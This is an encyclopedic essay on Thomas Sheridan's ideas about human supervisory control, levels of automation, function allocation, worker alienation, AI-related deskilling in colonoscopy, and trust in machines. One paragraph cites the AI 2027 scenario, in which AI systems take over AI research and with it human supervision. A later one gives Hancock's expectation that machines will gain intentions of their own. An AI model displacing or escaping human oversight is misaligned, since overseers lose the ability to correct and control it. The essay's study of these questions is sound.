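# Thomas B. Sheridan's speculations on future relations between humans and automation

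## Sheridan's 1996 chapter and the idea of the human supervisor

Thomas B. Sheridan, born in 1929, is an American engineer who spent most of his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he studied how people control machines at a distance and how their work changes once the machines can run by themselves. In 1996 he published "Speculations on Future Relations Between Humans and Automation", a short chapter in a research volume. In this field, automation means machines and computers doing tasks that people would otherwise do, including sensing and deciding as well as acting. Examples include an autopilot that holds an altitude and a program that reads an X-ray.

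Much of Sheridan's work uses two ideas that predate the 1996 chapter, and his forecasts are hard to understand without them. In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine, watches it work and steps in when needed, while the machine runs the task itself. The levels of automation are a scale that starts with the human doing everything and ends with the computer acting and ignoring the human.

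In his *Fellow Profile* for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), the professional body for people who fit machines and jobs to their users, Sheridan traces his interest in the field to his time as a young officer at an Air Force medical laboratory in Dayton, Ohio. He was an experimental subject there, riding centrifuges and ejection seats and making parachute jumps. He went on to study bioengineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, took a doctorate at MIT that included psychology courses at Harvard, and later directed MIT's Human-Machine Systems Laboratory. He was president of both HFES and the engineering society for systems, man and cybernetics. Three of his former students were working astronauts when he filled in the profile.

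### The chapter and its volume

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Mustapha Mouloua edited *Automation and Human Performance* (1996), which Lawrence Erlbaum Associates published in a series on human factors in transportation. In its description of the book, the publisher criticized earlier research on automation as fragmentary. People who studied cockpits had little contact with those who studied operating theatres or ships' bridges, although a principle from one setting might well hold in another. The description covers problems ranging from small inefficiencies to catastrophic accidents.

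Most of *Automation and Human Performance* is about things that had already happened or been measured. It opens with four chapters of theory. The next eight cover what automation does to human performance, with subjects such as vigilance, mental workload and the monitoring of automatic systems. Eight more cover particular settings, including air traffic control, motor vehicles, medicine and oil pipelines. Part IV, "Future Trends", follows with just two chapters. Sheridan's comes first and runs to about twelve pages. The other, "Teleology for Technology" by the psychologist Peter Hancock, is about three times as long and is about what purpose machines should serve.

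According to the publisher's one-sentence summary, Part IV speculates on the future relationship between humans and automation, then sets that relationship against the "grand purpose" of designing such technology. Judging by the titles, Sheridan wrote about the relationship and Hancock about the purpose. Only claims that name the 1996 chapter are based on it. Everything else credited to Sheridan comes from his other texts, mainly a 1978 report, a 1991 address and a 2014 article.

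Sheridan also discussed the future in a keynote, "Automation and Human Performance: Looking Ahead into the 21st Century", which opens the 1997 conference volume *Human-Automation Interaction*. He was evidently the person this research community asked about the future in the mid-1990s.

### An awkward adolescence

Sheridan's two-page essay "Automation", on the HFES website, comes closest to stating the mood in which he speculated. The essay itself is undated, but HFES lists it as his 1991 presidential address, with a copyright line from the same year, five years before the chapter. Some of the wording may be later than the talk. In a preface of March 2005 to *The Human Face of Technology*, the collection that contains the address, Hancock explains that some past presidents had revised their contributions from old notes, and he refers to Sheridan's piece as "notes". An editor's query about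 a repeated passage also remains in the text. The content fits 1991 well enough, since it describes automation in the home and the car as only just arriving.

In *Automation*, Sheridan writes that the technology began more or less in the 1940s, got a boost from cheap computers in the 1960s and 1970s, and had by then reached "awkward adolescence" after a childhood "full of promise and user tolerance". He says engineers had failed to keep their promises of versatile robots for manufacturing and artificial intelligence for medical diagnosis and language translation. But automation had become common in factories, process plants, aircraft, hospitals and the marketplace, and he expected the gains to continue at a steady pace.

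Sheridan had seen one round of large promises come to little, but he had also seen autopilots and plant controllers come into daily use with people sitting beside them. Drawing on that experience, he used the address to call it "silly" to treat automation and human intelligence as mutually exclusive, as in the long-running argument over whether to send astronauts or robots into space, because some combination of the two works better than either alone. He thought that combination usually took the form of a human supervising a machine.

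### What a supervisor does

The idea comes from remote handling. When an operator on Earth steers a mechanical arm on the Moon, each command takes more than a second to arrive, and the picture of its effect takes as long to come back. An operator who tries to guide the arm continuously is always reacting to an out-of-date picture. The operator can avoid this problem by giving the arm a small goal, such as closing on an object until it touches, and letting a computer at the far end carry it out. This also helps when there is no delay, because a local computer can react to a slipping object faster than a distant person can.

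A machine of this kind is a telerobot. In *Space Telerobotics*, Fong and colleagues quote the distinctions Sheridan drew in 1995. A teleoperator lets a person move about, sense and handle things at a distance. A robot senses and acts on its surroundings autonomously, with what looks like human intelligence. A telerobot is a teleoperator that behaves as a robot for short periods between instructions from its human supervisor.

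The MIT laboratory built such systems. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan describe SUPERMAN, a computer-controlled manipulator that could perform complicated tasks in real time. The operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task, and the machine carried out the well-defined subtasks under the operator's supervision. This division depended on how well each part could be specified in advance, not on how hard it was to do by hand.

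By the time of his address, Sheridan had divided the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. A robot vacuum cleaner is a simple example of supervisory control, and its owner performs all six.

1. **Planning.** The owner decides that the machine should clean the kitchen and the hall on weekday mornings, and should stay out of the corner where the dog has its water bowl.
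2. **Programming.** She turns this into instructions, by setting a schedule in a telephone app and drawing a forbidden zone on the map of the flat.
3. **Monitoring.** While the machine runs she glances at the map now and then, or just listens for the motor from the next room.
4. **Diagnosing.** The motor stops. The app reports a blocked brush, but the brush looks clean, and it takes her a minute to find the sock wound round the axle behind it.
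5. **Intervening.** She cuts the sock free and restarts the machine, or gives up and sweeps the hall with a broom.
6. **Learning.** From then on she checks the floor for socks the night before, and she knows that "blocked brush" can mean the axle.

The machine now does the sweeping, and its owner has six jobs instead of one. They are mostly lighter jobs, and when all goes well only monitoring is needed. But they require different abilities from sweeping, which is physical work. Diagnosis, for example, requires some idea of how the machine works and what its messages do and do not cover. In the address, Sheridan expected this shift to be general, with perceptual and motor skills becoming less important and the cognitive work of supervision more important. He therefore urged his colleagues to find practical ways of working out people's mental models, meaning how users think a machine behaves.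 He admitted that the art was "still very primitive" and that some people doubted it was possible at all.

Sheridan also asked specialists in the profession to learn to measure costs and benefits in terms of what individuals value as well as in dollars, because nobody would give them ready-made performance criteria any longer. He wanted them to study what people do across a whole day, rather than what they say they do, since he expected work and the rest of life to mix. He added that such observation had to preserve anonymity or be ethically defensible in some other way.

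The six functions list the supervisor's duties, but Sheridan wrote that even with this breakdown, it remained hard to understand the proper human role in each context. He doubted that one model could cover all of supervisory control, and compared the attempt to modelling "management". The comparison is apt because warehouse and orchestra managers both plan, monitor and intervene, but knowing this does little to help us decide how much either should delegate.

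### Levels of automation

Sheridan's other well-known idea is a scale of how much to leave to the machine. It first appeared in a technical report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, in particular their manipulators and sensors, and treated the operator's part as varying with the degree of automation. The original scale has ten steps, but the version in *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014), an article in an aviation-safety magazine, has nine.

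| Step | What the computer does | What that leaves to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The whole task |
| 2 | Suggests many ways of doing the task | Choosing a way and carrying it out |
| 3 | Puts the possible ways in order of priority | Choosing a way and carrying it out |
| 4 | Recommends one way | Accepting or rejecting it, and carrying out the task |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Approval |
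| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | A veto, for as long as the time lasts |
| 7 | Chooses, acts, and always informs the person | Knowledge of what it did |
| 8 | Chooses, acts, and informs the person only on request | Knowledge, for a person who asks |
| 9 | Chooses, acts, and ignores the person | Nothing |

In the best-known published version of the ten-step list, the extra step is the ninth, in which the computer informs the person only if it decides to.

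The same device can sit at different points on this scale. Suppose a household has gone out and left the heating on, and the thermostat detects no one at home. At step 5, it sends the owner a message proposing to turn the heating down and does nothing until she taps "yes". At step 6, the message gives her ten minutes to object before the temperature drops. At step 8, the thermostat turns the heating down without any message, and she can find out by opening the log. An owner who never looks at her phone therefore keeps heating an empty house at step 5, whereas at step 6 her silence lets the temperature drop, even if the sensor has missed a sleeping guest.

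Pilots, air traffic controllers and human factors specialists had argued for years about whether an operator should stay "in the loop", taking part in the task moment by moment, or become a supervisor of automation. Sheridan thought this framing was too crude. Using the scale, he replied in the 2014 article that the choice was never binary and that people really disagreed about which level to use. Cockpits had had autopilots and flight management systems for many years. Controllers' workstations had nothing comparable, although tools at steps 2 to 5 were beginning to appear there.

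Together with the six functions, the scale also shows where supervision begins and ends. Up to step 4, the person carries out the task, with advice. From step 5, the machine carries it out, and the person can only approve or veto its action or find out what it did. By step 8, the supervisor has to remember to ask in order to monitor the machine, and at step 9 there is no supervisor.

A single number cannot fully describe the automation of most jobs, because they have several parts. A robot vacuum cleaner picks its own path around the table legs without human input, which is roughly step 8, but it does not set the days it runs. To address this problem, Sheridan, Parasuraman and the psychologist Christopher Wickens in 2000 split automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. A designer could then automate each stage to a different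 degree.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thought this did not go far enough. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) calls the original list "mind-limiting" because it suggests that more automation must mean less human control, and he thinks the four stages still imply that full automation is the goal. The first criticism seems right. The owner of a cleaning robot who draws a forbidden zone on a map has a good deal of control over it even though it sweeps entirely by itself, and a one-dimensional scale cannot show both. The second criticism applies more to how others have used the list than to Sheridan. Shneiderman notes that Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". In the 2014 article, Sheridan read much of the research as favouring some intermediate level over either full automation or full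 human control, so he can hardly have seen full automation as the goal.

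## Which work Sheridan expected people to keep

Sheridan expected machines to take over the tasks that engineers understand well enough to specify in advance. People would keep the rest, and more and more of what they kept would be supervising. *Superman*, Brooks and Sheridan's 1979 report on their undersea manipulator, gives Sheridan's short version of this rule as "We automate what we understand and can predict", with the remainder left to a supervisor in the "hope" that she can cope. Under this rule, people keep a task because nobody has worked out how a machine could do it, whether or not people do it well.

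In the 1970s divers worked about four times as fast as mechanical arms controlled from either a submersible or a ship. But keeping anyone alive below about 100 metres took elaborate equipment, and divers in the North Sea died at a high rate. Brooks and Sheridan expected better arms and computers to eliminate the diver's advantage in dexterity. That would leave sensing and thinking, which a person could do equally well from the surface. So they wanted to move the operator onto the ship, where she would interpret the scene and direct the machine.

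The *Superman* experiments mostly support Sheridan's view that a person and a machine do better together than either does alone. Operators fetched tools, took off nuts, turned valves and dug in plastic beads that stood in for the seabed, sometimes under manual control and sometimes with a computer running part of the task. Even with no time delay and a clear view, the computer improved on every kind of manual control but one. The exception was a system in which the operator moved a master arm, the remote arm copied it, and she felt the forces on the remote arm in her hand. An operator with such direct contact had less to gain from a computer. The experiments didn't compare the computer with and without a person, so they test only whether the two together do better than a person alone.

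In his 1991 address Sheridan went further and wrote that automation "has not replaced people and never will". He probably meant that automated systems always need people somewhere to plan, watch and repair them, not that machines never take anyone's job, since the same text lists actual unemployment among automation's harms. That was a fair description of the factories and cockpits of 1991, but "never" is harder to defend because the rule about predictability does not support it. As engineers come to understand and predict more, the human share of the work shrinks.

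In a 1997 handbook chapter on allocating tasks, Sheridan wrote that people should deal with the "big picture" while the computer copes with the details. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, quote this as one of the two simplest answers they could find to the question of how to divide the work. By contrast, the publisher of *Human-Automation Interaction*, the volume with Sheridan's 1997 keynote, describes many automated systems as having already "replaced the human component as a key element".

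### The frontier of supervisory control

Sheridan also drew the rule as a diagram, which appears in *Social Implications*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides that cites his 1992 book *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control*. One axis runs from completely predictable to unpredictable tasks, and the other from fully manual to fully automatic control. Each corner has a name, and the table adds an everyday example for each.

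| | Fully manual | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|
| **Completely predictable** | "Menial labor": a clerk stamps the same form all day | "Automation best": a machine stamps the forms |
| **Unpredictable** | "Human best": a paramedic treats someone trapped in a wrecked car | "Ultimate robot": a machine does the paramedic's job unaided |

The "supervisory control frontier" lies between menial labour, which wastes a person's abilities, and the ultimate robot, which nobody has built. A paramedic who tells a robot arm where to cut and lets it make the cut is working somewhere near the frontier. Brooks and Sheridan published an earlier graph of the frontier in 1979, with "task entropy", meaning how unpredictable a task is, on one axis.

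The name "frontier" suggests a line that moves, and nothing in the diagram stops it short of the far corner. The diagram shows the ultimate robot on the same axes as the clerk. It therefore supports a forecast that people will keep moving to less predictable work, but not the claim that automation will "never" reach the far corner.

Critics of function allocation (deciding which parts of a job go to people and which to machines) had seen this problem much earlier. The field began in 1951 with a list, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, of what people do better (perceiving patterns, improvising, reasoning from examples and exercising judgment) and where machines are better (speed, force, routine work and deduction). De Winter and Dodou report the psychologist James Reason's 1987 objection that a machine should do any task someone can describe exactly, and that the remaining tasks need a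 flexible human being. Fitts himself had been harsher in 1962, writing that if we cannot build a machine to do what a person does, that only shows how little psychology we know.

De Winter and Dodou think the paradox fails because Fitts's list includes abilities that nobody can describe in mechanical terms, but their own examples make this hard to accept. According to the 1951 report, no one had built a machine capable of inductive reasoning, yet de Winter and Dodou acknowledge that computers now do it through machine learning. This is also a problem for Sheridan's rule, because a system that learns from examples can take over a task that no engineer has managed to describe. We can therefore automate more than "what we understand".

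### Six stages, from one pair of hands to many machines

The diagram has no dates or order of events, but Sheridan (2020) gives a sequence in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, a reissue of a much older essay. It covers 1940 to 1985, although he must have finished it after July 1988, since he mentions the shooting-down of an airliner over the Persian Gulf.

Sheridan divides the period into three fifteen-year phases. Engineers first learned to fit displays and controls to the human body. They then borrowed equations from control theory to describe the operator, which could predict a person's response with 95 per cent accuracy in well-defined tasks such as steering. After 1970, because of the computer, they turned their attention to thinking. Sheridan suspected that this last change was partly forced on them, because machines were taking over stimulus-and-response work first, and this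 was the work engineers could model best.

A new phase followed, that of the telerobot, and Sheridan describes its development in six stages. Applied to a valve on a seabed pipeline, they look like this:

1. A diver turns the valve by hand.
2. The operator sits elsewhere and turns it with a joystick while watching a screen.
3. A computer improves the picture on the screen. It also carries out stored commands, such as a quarter-turn, without checking the result.
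4. The computer answers the operator's questions and lets her rehearse the job in simulation. With sensors at the valve it can correct the arm's movements, so that for short periods the arm is a robot.
5. Two computers now share this work, at any distance from each other. One helps the operator to plan, teach, monitor and diagnose. The other sits beside the valve and does the job quickly and reliably.
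6. One person supervises many valves, each with its own computer on site.

In the first five stages, each task has one operator, however far removed she is from it. In the sixth, a human role remains, but one person can fill it for work that used to occupy several people.

That person also needs room to make mistakes. Sheridan noted that the public expects doctors, engineers and managers to make no errors but also to produce new ideas, which take trial and error. Many analysts of industrial accidents concluded that operators with more freedom to make small errors would have found out for themselves what was going wrong in time to prevent the large ones. This follows from the rule about predictability. If the supervisor is there to handle cases that nobody foresaw, holding her to a fixed procedure defeats that purpose.

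### Three test cases

Suppose a mathematician wants a version of a long proof in which a program has checked every step. She directs dozens of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools, and each works on its own part of the proof. This would closely match Sheridan's stage six, except that the work involves proofs instead of valves.

Translating a known proof into a form that a computer will accept would fit Sheridan's diagram less well. The goal is exact, but nobody could script the steps to reach it, and his single axis of predictability does not distinguish between an exact goal and a predictable route. The agents can work without a script because a program immediately checks whether each step is valid. That program also does much of the monitoring that Sheridan assigned to the supervisor. How easily someone can check a result may now be a better guide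 to what machines will take over than how predictable the work is.

In 1991, Sheridan listed medical diagnosis among the broken promises. Twenty years later, de Winter and Dodou included statistical prediction by computer among the activities in which machines were competing with human judgement. Suppose a diagnostic system was right on 80 of 100 very hard cases, while a physician working alone was right on 40.

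That would cast doubt on his view that the human and machine together do better than either alone. A physician who reviews the system's answers can improve only the 20 it gets wrong, and she might change some of the 80 it gets right. The pair would outperform the system only if she could tell fairly reliably which answers were wrong, and that may be difficult for a doctor who would have solved 40 of the cases unaided.

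The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, challenges "never". Its scenario *AI 2027* (2025) describes AI systems that take over AI research from people. A scenario proves nothing by itself, but the job in this one nearly matches Sheridan's list of what a supervisor does. AI researchers plan experiments, program them, watch them run, work out what went wrong and learn from the result. If machines take over that job, they will have taken over supervision too, and people will no longer be able to stay in the work by moving up to supervise it.

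### Deciding what is good

Sheridan wrote in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* that the AI community was already trying to take over planning. Of the roles left for people, he wrote that "perhaps the single final role is deciding on value", meaning deciding what is good and what is not. He added that nobody he knew claimed a computer could do that.

This did not reassure him, because it left engineers with a dilemma he called determinism versus free will. They were used to being given a system's goals and treating the operator as a predictable component. They can do neither if the operator's job is to supply the goals. An ambulance dispatcher, for example, weighs minutes saved for one patient against risk to another on every shift, and she probably could not say how much risk she would accept to save a minute. A computer that advises her needs that figure to rank the options. Economists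 had proposed measuring such preferences as "utility", a number for how much a person values each outcome, but Sheridan noted that psychologists had cast doubt on the method. Engineers could not test the system without assuming that the dispatcher was predictable, and that assumption would rule out the free choice of goals she was there to provide.

Computers now do part of what Sheridan's acquaintances thought they could not. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a language model to judge other models' answers. Given a question and several answers, it writes principles that suit the question, then uses them to criticize and score each answer. But training rewarded it when its scores agreed with existing labels that marked one answer as better than another, so those labels determined which principles were worth having.

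We should separate applying values from choosing them. Machines can apply a standard, and they can state one that is only implicit in a set of examples, but the researchers still chose the examples. Sheridan's last human role remains in the narrower form of choosing values, though it now depends less on what computers cannot do than on whom people allow to set the standard.

The choice of a standard also underlay a dispute in Sheridan's own profession. *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) records a debate that Sheridan organized and chaired at the 1997 meeting of HFES, on the motion that allocating functions between humans and machines "can never be done on a rational basis". Harold Van Cott and Richard Pew spoke for the motion, and David Woods and Peter Hancock spoke against it. If the motion is true, it undermines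 Sheridan's forecast as advice, because we can observe which work people keep but cannot say which work they ought to keep.

Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, thought that researchers had since come to firmly favor rational allocation. Their evidence was adaptive automation, in which a system moves tasks between person and machine from moment to moment. One such system let Apache helicopter pilots negotiate with the automation over who would do which flight task. Others estimate from brain, heart and eye signals when an operator needs help. Adaptive automation is rational once everyone agrees that the aim is to balance workload and improve performance, but it does not help people who disagree about the aim. In 2019, Janssen, Donker and colleagues still called allocation a hard problem in *History and future of human-automation interaction*,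 citing Sheridan's analysis from 2000 that researchers differ over the criteria.

Woods had argued in 1997 that allocation could be rational, but De Winter and Dodou describe how he and Sidney Dekker advised designers in 2002 to stop asking "who does what". They argued that giving a task to a computer creates new strengths and weaknesses that nobody planned, rather than simply cancelling a human weakness. This is also an objection to Sheridan's diagram, which treats a task as the same on either side of the frontier. Janssen and colleagues give the example of driver assistance, which designers meant to free drivers to watch the traffic, but which made them more likely to do something unrelated to driving.

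In the chapter after Sheridan's in the 1996 volume, Hancock raises a different worry. He treats automation designed around people as one stage in a joint evolution of humans and machines, which he expects will eventually produce machines with intentions of their own. He thinks humans and machines can be sure of a future together only if they explicitly adopt goals that benefit both. Sheridan's six stages don't allow for this, since his telerobot gets its goals from the person in charge of it. If Hancock is right, people will have to negotiate what is good. Sheridan's dilemma about free will then applies to the machine too, and the supervisor can no longer assume that she is the only unpredictable part of the system.

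## Why Sheridan feared that automation would alienate people

Sheridan expected people to become supervisors of machines, but he thought the job could harm them. He called this harm alienation, meaning that automation separates people from their work, their skills, other people and their sense of responsibility.

Sociologists already used "alienation" more narrowly than Sheridan did. In a thesis on technology and work, Shepard counts powerlessness, meaninglessness and social isolation among the parts of alienation, and expects workers to feel more powerless the more finely their employer divides the labour. Sheridan's use of the word covers such feelings, but also events such as losing a job.

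### From the 1980 article to the 2002 book

MIT's magazine *Technology Review* published Sheridan's article "Computer Control and Human Alienation" in October 1980. In 2014, Sheridan wrote that the article had described several ways computers alienate their users. People often do not understand how the automation works or why it is doing what it does, so they do not quite trust it. Yet they admire it and sometimes expect it to know more than it does, which gets them into trouble when conditions are unusual. He credited Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, with a related point. Like the golem, the monster of Jewish legend, a computer does what its programmers told it to do, which may not be what its users want.

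This makes the 1980 article sound as if it were mostly about understanding and trust. But in 2014 Sheridan was writing for pilots and air traffic controllers, and he may have picked out the parts that concerned them.

His later texts cover much more. Martin and colleagues describe a 1983 conference paper in which Sheridan and others discussed how to adapt automation to people, culture and society. His essay on man-machine systems gave alienation six meanings, and his 1991 address gave it twelve components. His 1992 book, *Telerobotics, Automation and Human Supervisory Control*, has a chapter on social implications. The 1996 chapter followed, and his 2002 book, *Humans and Automation*, has a chapter called "Social Issues of Humans and Automation". Andrew's (2003) review of the 2002 book mentions its treatment of misplaced trust, misplaced distrust and the loss of dignity when a person becomes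 a "button-pusher".

### What alienation consists of

Sheridan listed the twelve components in a single sentence of the address and did not explain them. He and his contemporaries described most of the mechanisms behind them in other texts.

The most literal component of this alienation is distance from the task. A diver who becomes an operator on a ship no longer touches the valve, so she can't feel that the thread is stiff. If she programs a job in the afternoon and the machine runs it overnight, she is also separated from it in time, and in the morning she can only work out what went wrong from the log. She may also lose her colleagues, which Sheridan called "desocialization", because a dive needs a crew, whereas one supervisor can look after several machines alone.

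If one person can do the work of a crew, the rest of the crew may lose their jobs. Sheridan listed "threatened or actual unemployment", so the threat of a layoff can alienate workers even if it never happens. Those who keep their jobs face what he called an erratic mental workload. Zuboff (1981) describes an airline pilot, Thomas Lindstrom, who now watches computer controls make all the flight decisions. On a good flight he has nothing to do, and he is "bored—and angry".

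On a bad flight such a pilot suddenly has too much to do. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, pointed out that when a person has to take over, something has probably gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. The operator should therefore be more skilled and less busy than average then. An operator out of practice probably lacks that skill, and having to correct her own clumsy control is likely to make her busier. Sheridan suggested in 2014 that automation might take over when a person's workload became too high, but he doubted that anyone could measure workload quickly and reliably enough.

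Bainbridge also explained how operators lose skill. Those who learn a plant by running it build up knowledge of how it behaves, which they use to devise strategies for new situations. People who only monitor the machine rarely need this knowledge, so it becomes harder to recall. In his essay, Sheridan added that deskilling brings a loss of identity, so a welder who now watches a welding robot may wonder whether she is still a welder.

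Workers may also have less say over their day. Sheridan lists the "centralization of management control" together with the worker's loss of control. Computers make this easier because a manager can set the pace of work and check the results from another building, but they do not make it inevitable. Brey (1999) defines worker autonomy as workers' control over their own work situation, and argues that digital networks can either threaten or enhance it, depending on what happens inside the organization that introduces them.

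Several components of alienation concern the computer's strangeness. Users who know little about technology may find a computer's power intimidating, and an operator who cannot tell what a telerobot will do next becomes, in Sheridan's words, "mystified and anxious". The MIT OpenCourseWare slides cite Nadine Sarter and David Woods's explanation that people can come to see a machine as an agent with a will of its own when it has a lot of authority but gives little feedback. Sheridan also listed misplaced trust, which mystification can lead to, and the abandonment of responsibility.

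Finally, a person may feel unproductive or even enslaved. The supervisor of a machine that runs well can finish a shift feeling that none of its plentiful output was her own work. If she also depends on the machine and has to come whenever it signals, she may feel that it is in charge. Sheridan called the telerobot a "slave" to its supervisor, and he worried that the supervisor would come to feel that their roles had reversed.

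The twelve components are different kinds of things. A layoff is an event, deskilling is a change in what someone can do, and a sense of enslavement is a feeling. We would need payrolls to find the first, performance tests to find the second, and interviews to find the third, so we could not determine whether automation alienates people with a single measurement.

### Three dilemmas about work

In the essay, Sheridan described the problem as a set of old dilemmas that the telerobot had made sharper. One is about free will, and three others concern work. He did not conclude that employers should avoid automation.

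One conflict is between reliability and creativity, and it underlies his view that supervisors need room to make mistakes. Some engineers wanted to eliminate human error by applying the same probabilistic risk analysis to people as to machine parts. Sheridan noted that it would be nice to confine trial and error to a laboratory, but plant operators meet new problems while the plant is running. American companies also had a financial reason to choose reliability, because lawsuits against professionals were at a record high. They went to great lengths to avoid departing from accepted standards.

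Another dilemma is how to use new technology without alienating people. Telerobots keep people out of dangerous places and extend their reach, force and precision, so Sheridan wanted to use them wherever they made practical and economic sense. But he also saw in them a "grim potential for alienation". Employers could hire more skilled and better-educated workers, who might cope better, but he recognized that this might be unaffordable, illegal or unethical. It would also do nothing for the workers already there. He thought the best ways to help operators were to educate them and to involve them in deciding whether to introduce the machines and then how to use them. This seems the better answer because it directly addresses the loss of control, but it works only if operators can refuse some of what is proposed.

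The last dilemma, objectivity against advocacy, is about Sheridan's own profession. The International Federation of Automatic Control had one technical group that modelled people mathematically as components of the system, and another that tried to make industrial work more satisfying. In some years of talks, the two groups had agreed that both views were essential but found them very hard to combine. Sheridan wanted "productivity" to cover both the output from a given amount of equipment, labour and money and the worker's feeling of being productive. A manager using this definition would still not know what to do when a change improves one and damages the other.

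### Loss of skill among endoscopists

Colonoscopy allows an unusually direct test of deskilling, because doctors can use AI one day and work without it the next. The AI marks suspected polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off by date. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

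They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average, so inexperience cannot explain the fall.

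Other things changed at the same time, however. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The rate also fell much more for the five female doctors, from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, than for the fourteen men, whose drop from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent could be due to chance.

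The result for examinations with AI is harder to interpret. Their detection rate in the later period was 25.3 per cent, also below the 28.4 per cent from before the AI arrived, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. If the doctors had lost only their ability to work unaided, we would expect the AI to have made up more of the loss. This suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too. Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude from the same figures that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered from using it.

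A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill from using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after its use. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before AI and 27.2 per cent after. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it, which was no different from the starting rate after adjustment. Some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

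Pedersen and colleagues think the Norwegian results may differ from the Polish ones because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Even a temporary loss would matter to one of Sheridan's supervisors, because she has to take over from a machine she uses every day and cannot first spend some months working without it.

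There is little other evidence. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in the Polish study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later work of six endoscopists and found that training with AI may help beginners. All these doctors still handled the instrument themselves, so the studies do not test the deeper deskilling Sheridan described, in which the operator stops doing the task and does something else instead.

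### Counting lost jobs

A count of layoffs can overstate or understate the harm from automation, even though unemployment looks easier to measure. Suppose an insurer lays off 200 claims clerks and blames AI, while 300 builders and electricians find work on a data centre outside the same town. Employment has risen by 100, but that does not help clerks who lack the skills for construction work, and the new jobs will end when the data centre is finished.

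We also do not know that the clerks lost their jobs because of AI. An employer who needs to save money may cite AI because it sounds modern. On the other hand, the count leaves out people the insurer would otherwise have hired. It also leaves out the clerks who stayed and wonder whether they will lose their jobs too, although Sheridan treated the threat of unemployment as a form of alienation.

### Limits on automation and the study of whole days

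Sheridan's 1991 address ends with the rule that users' education, expectations, creativity and responsibility must limit automation. He did not say how to apply it. A hospital choosing a pump that delivers drugs automatically might read the rule as follows:

- **Education:** the ward does not use any mode that the nurses have not learned.
- **Expectations:** the pump does not change a dose in a way that would surprise them.
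- **Creativity:** a nurse can depart from the standard programme for an unusual patient.
- **Responsibility:** if she has to answer for the dose, she can stop it.

Training raises the first of these limits and loss of skill would lower it, so the hospital would have to keep checking what its nurses can do. Someone would also have to enforce the rule, because the hospital's managers decide which pump to buy and may save money by ignoring all four limits. Sheridan's proposal to include workers in such decisions would help only if their objections could change the result.

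Sheridan also proposed that specialists observe people's whole day, which could easily create the surveillance that others fear. The MIT slides list employee monitoring as a threat to privacy, and Moore, Upchurch and Whittaker, in *Humans and Machines at Work*, treat monitoring, surveillance and automation as a single subject.

The anonymity Sheridan suggested is weak protection for a record this detailed. If the record shows when a nurse arrives, which ward she works on and when she leaves to collect her child, her colleagues can identify her without a name. Researchers could use it to see when her workload is too high, but a manager could also use it to see when she is idle. If the manager gets it, the research will add to the centralized control that Sheridan counted as alienation. Nurses would need the right to refuse, and the researchers would have to withhold individual records from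 the employer.

Even then, observation would miss much of what Sheridan wanted to know. It makes sense for studying workload and skill, but a nurse who feels useless or enslaved may do the same things as one who does not, so someone has to ask her how she feels.

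## Trust, authority and responsibility when machines act

A supervisor has to decide how far to trust a machine. She also needs to know whether she has the authority to overrule it and whether she will be held responsible for the result. These questions are separate, since a passenger trusts a lift without being responsible for it, while a ship's captain is responsible for the course an autopilot steered while she slept. Sheridan wrote about trust in his 1991 address, and about authority and responsibility mainly in his 2014 article, *Automation as alien*.

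### Seven grounds of trust

In the address, Sheridan listed seven things that he said make up trust in a machine, but he did not define them. A car's satnav can illustrate what each might mean.

| Ground of trust | What it could mean for a satnav |
|---|---|
| Reliability | It finds a good route day after day |
| Robustness | It keeps working in a tunnel, where it loses the satellite signal |
| Familiarity | The driver has used it for years |
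| Understandability | She can work out why it avoided the motorway |
| Explication of intention | It announces each turn before she reaches it |
| Usefulness | It saves her time |
| Dependence | She could no longer find the way without it |

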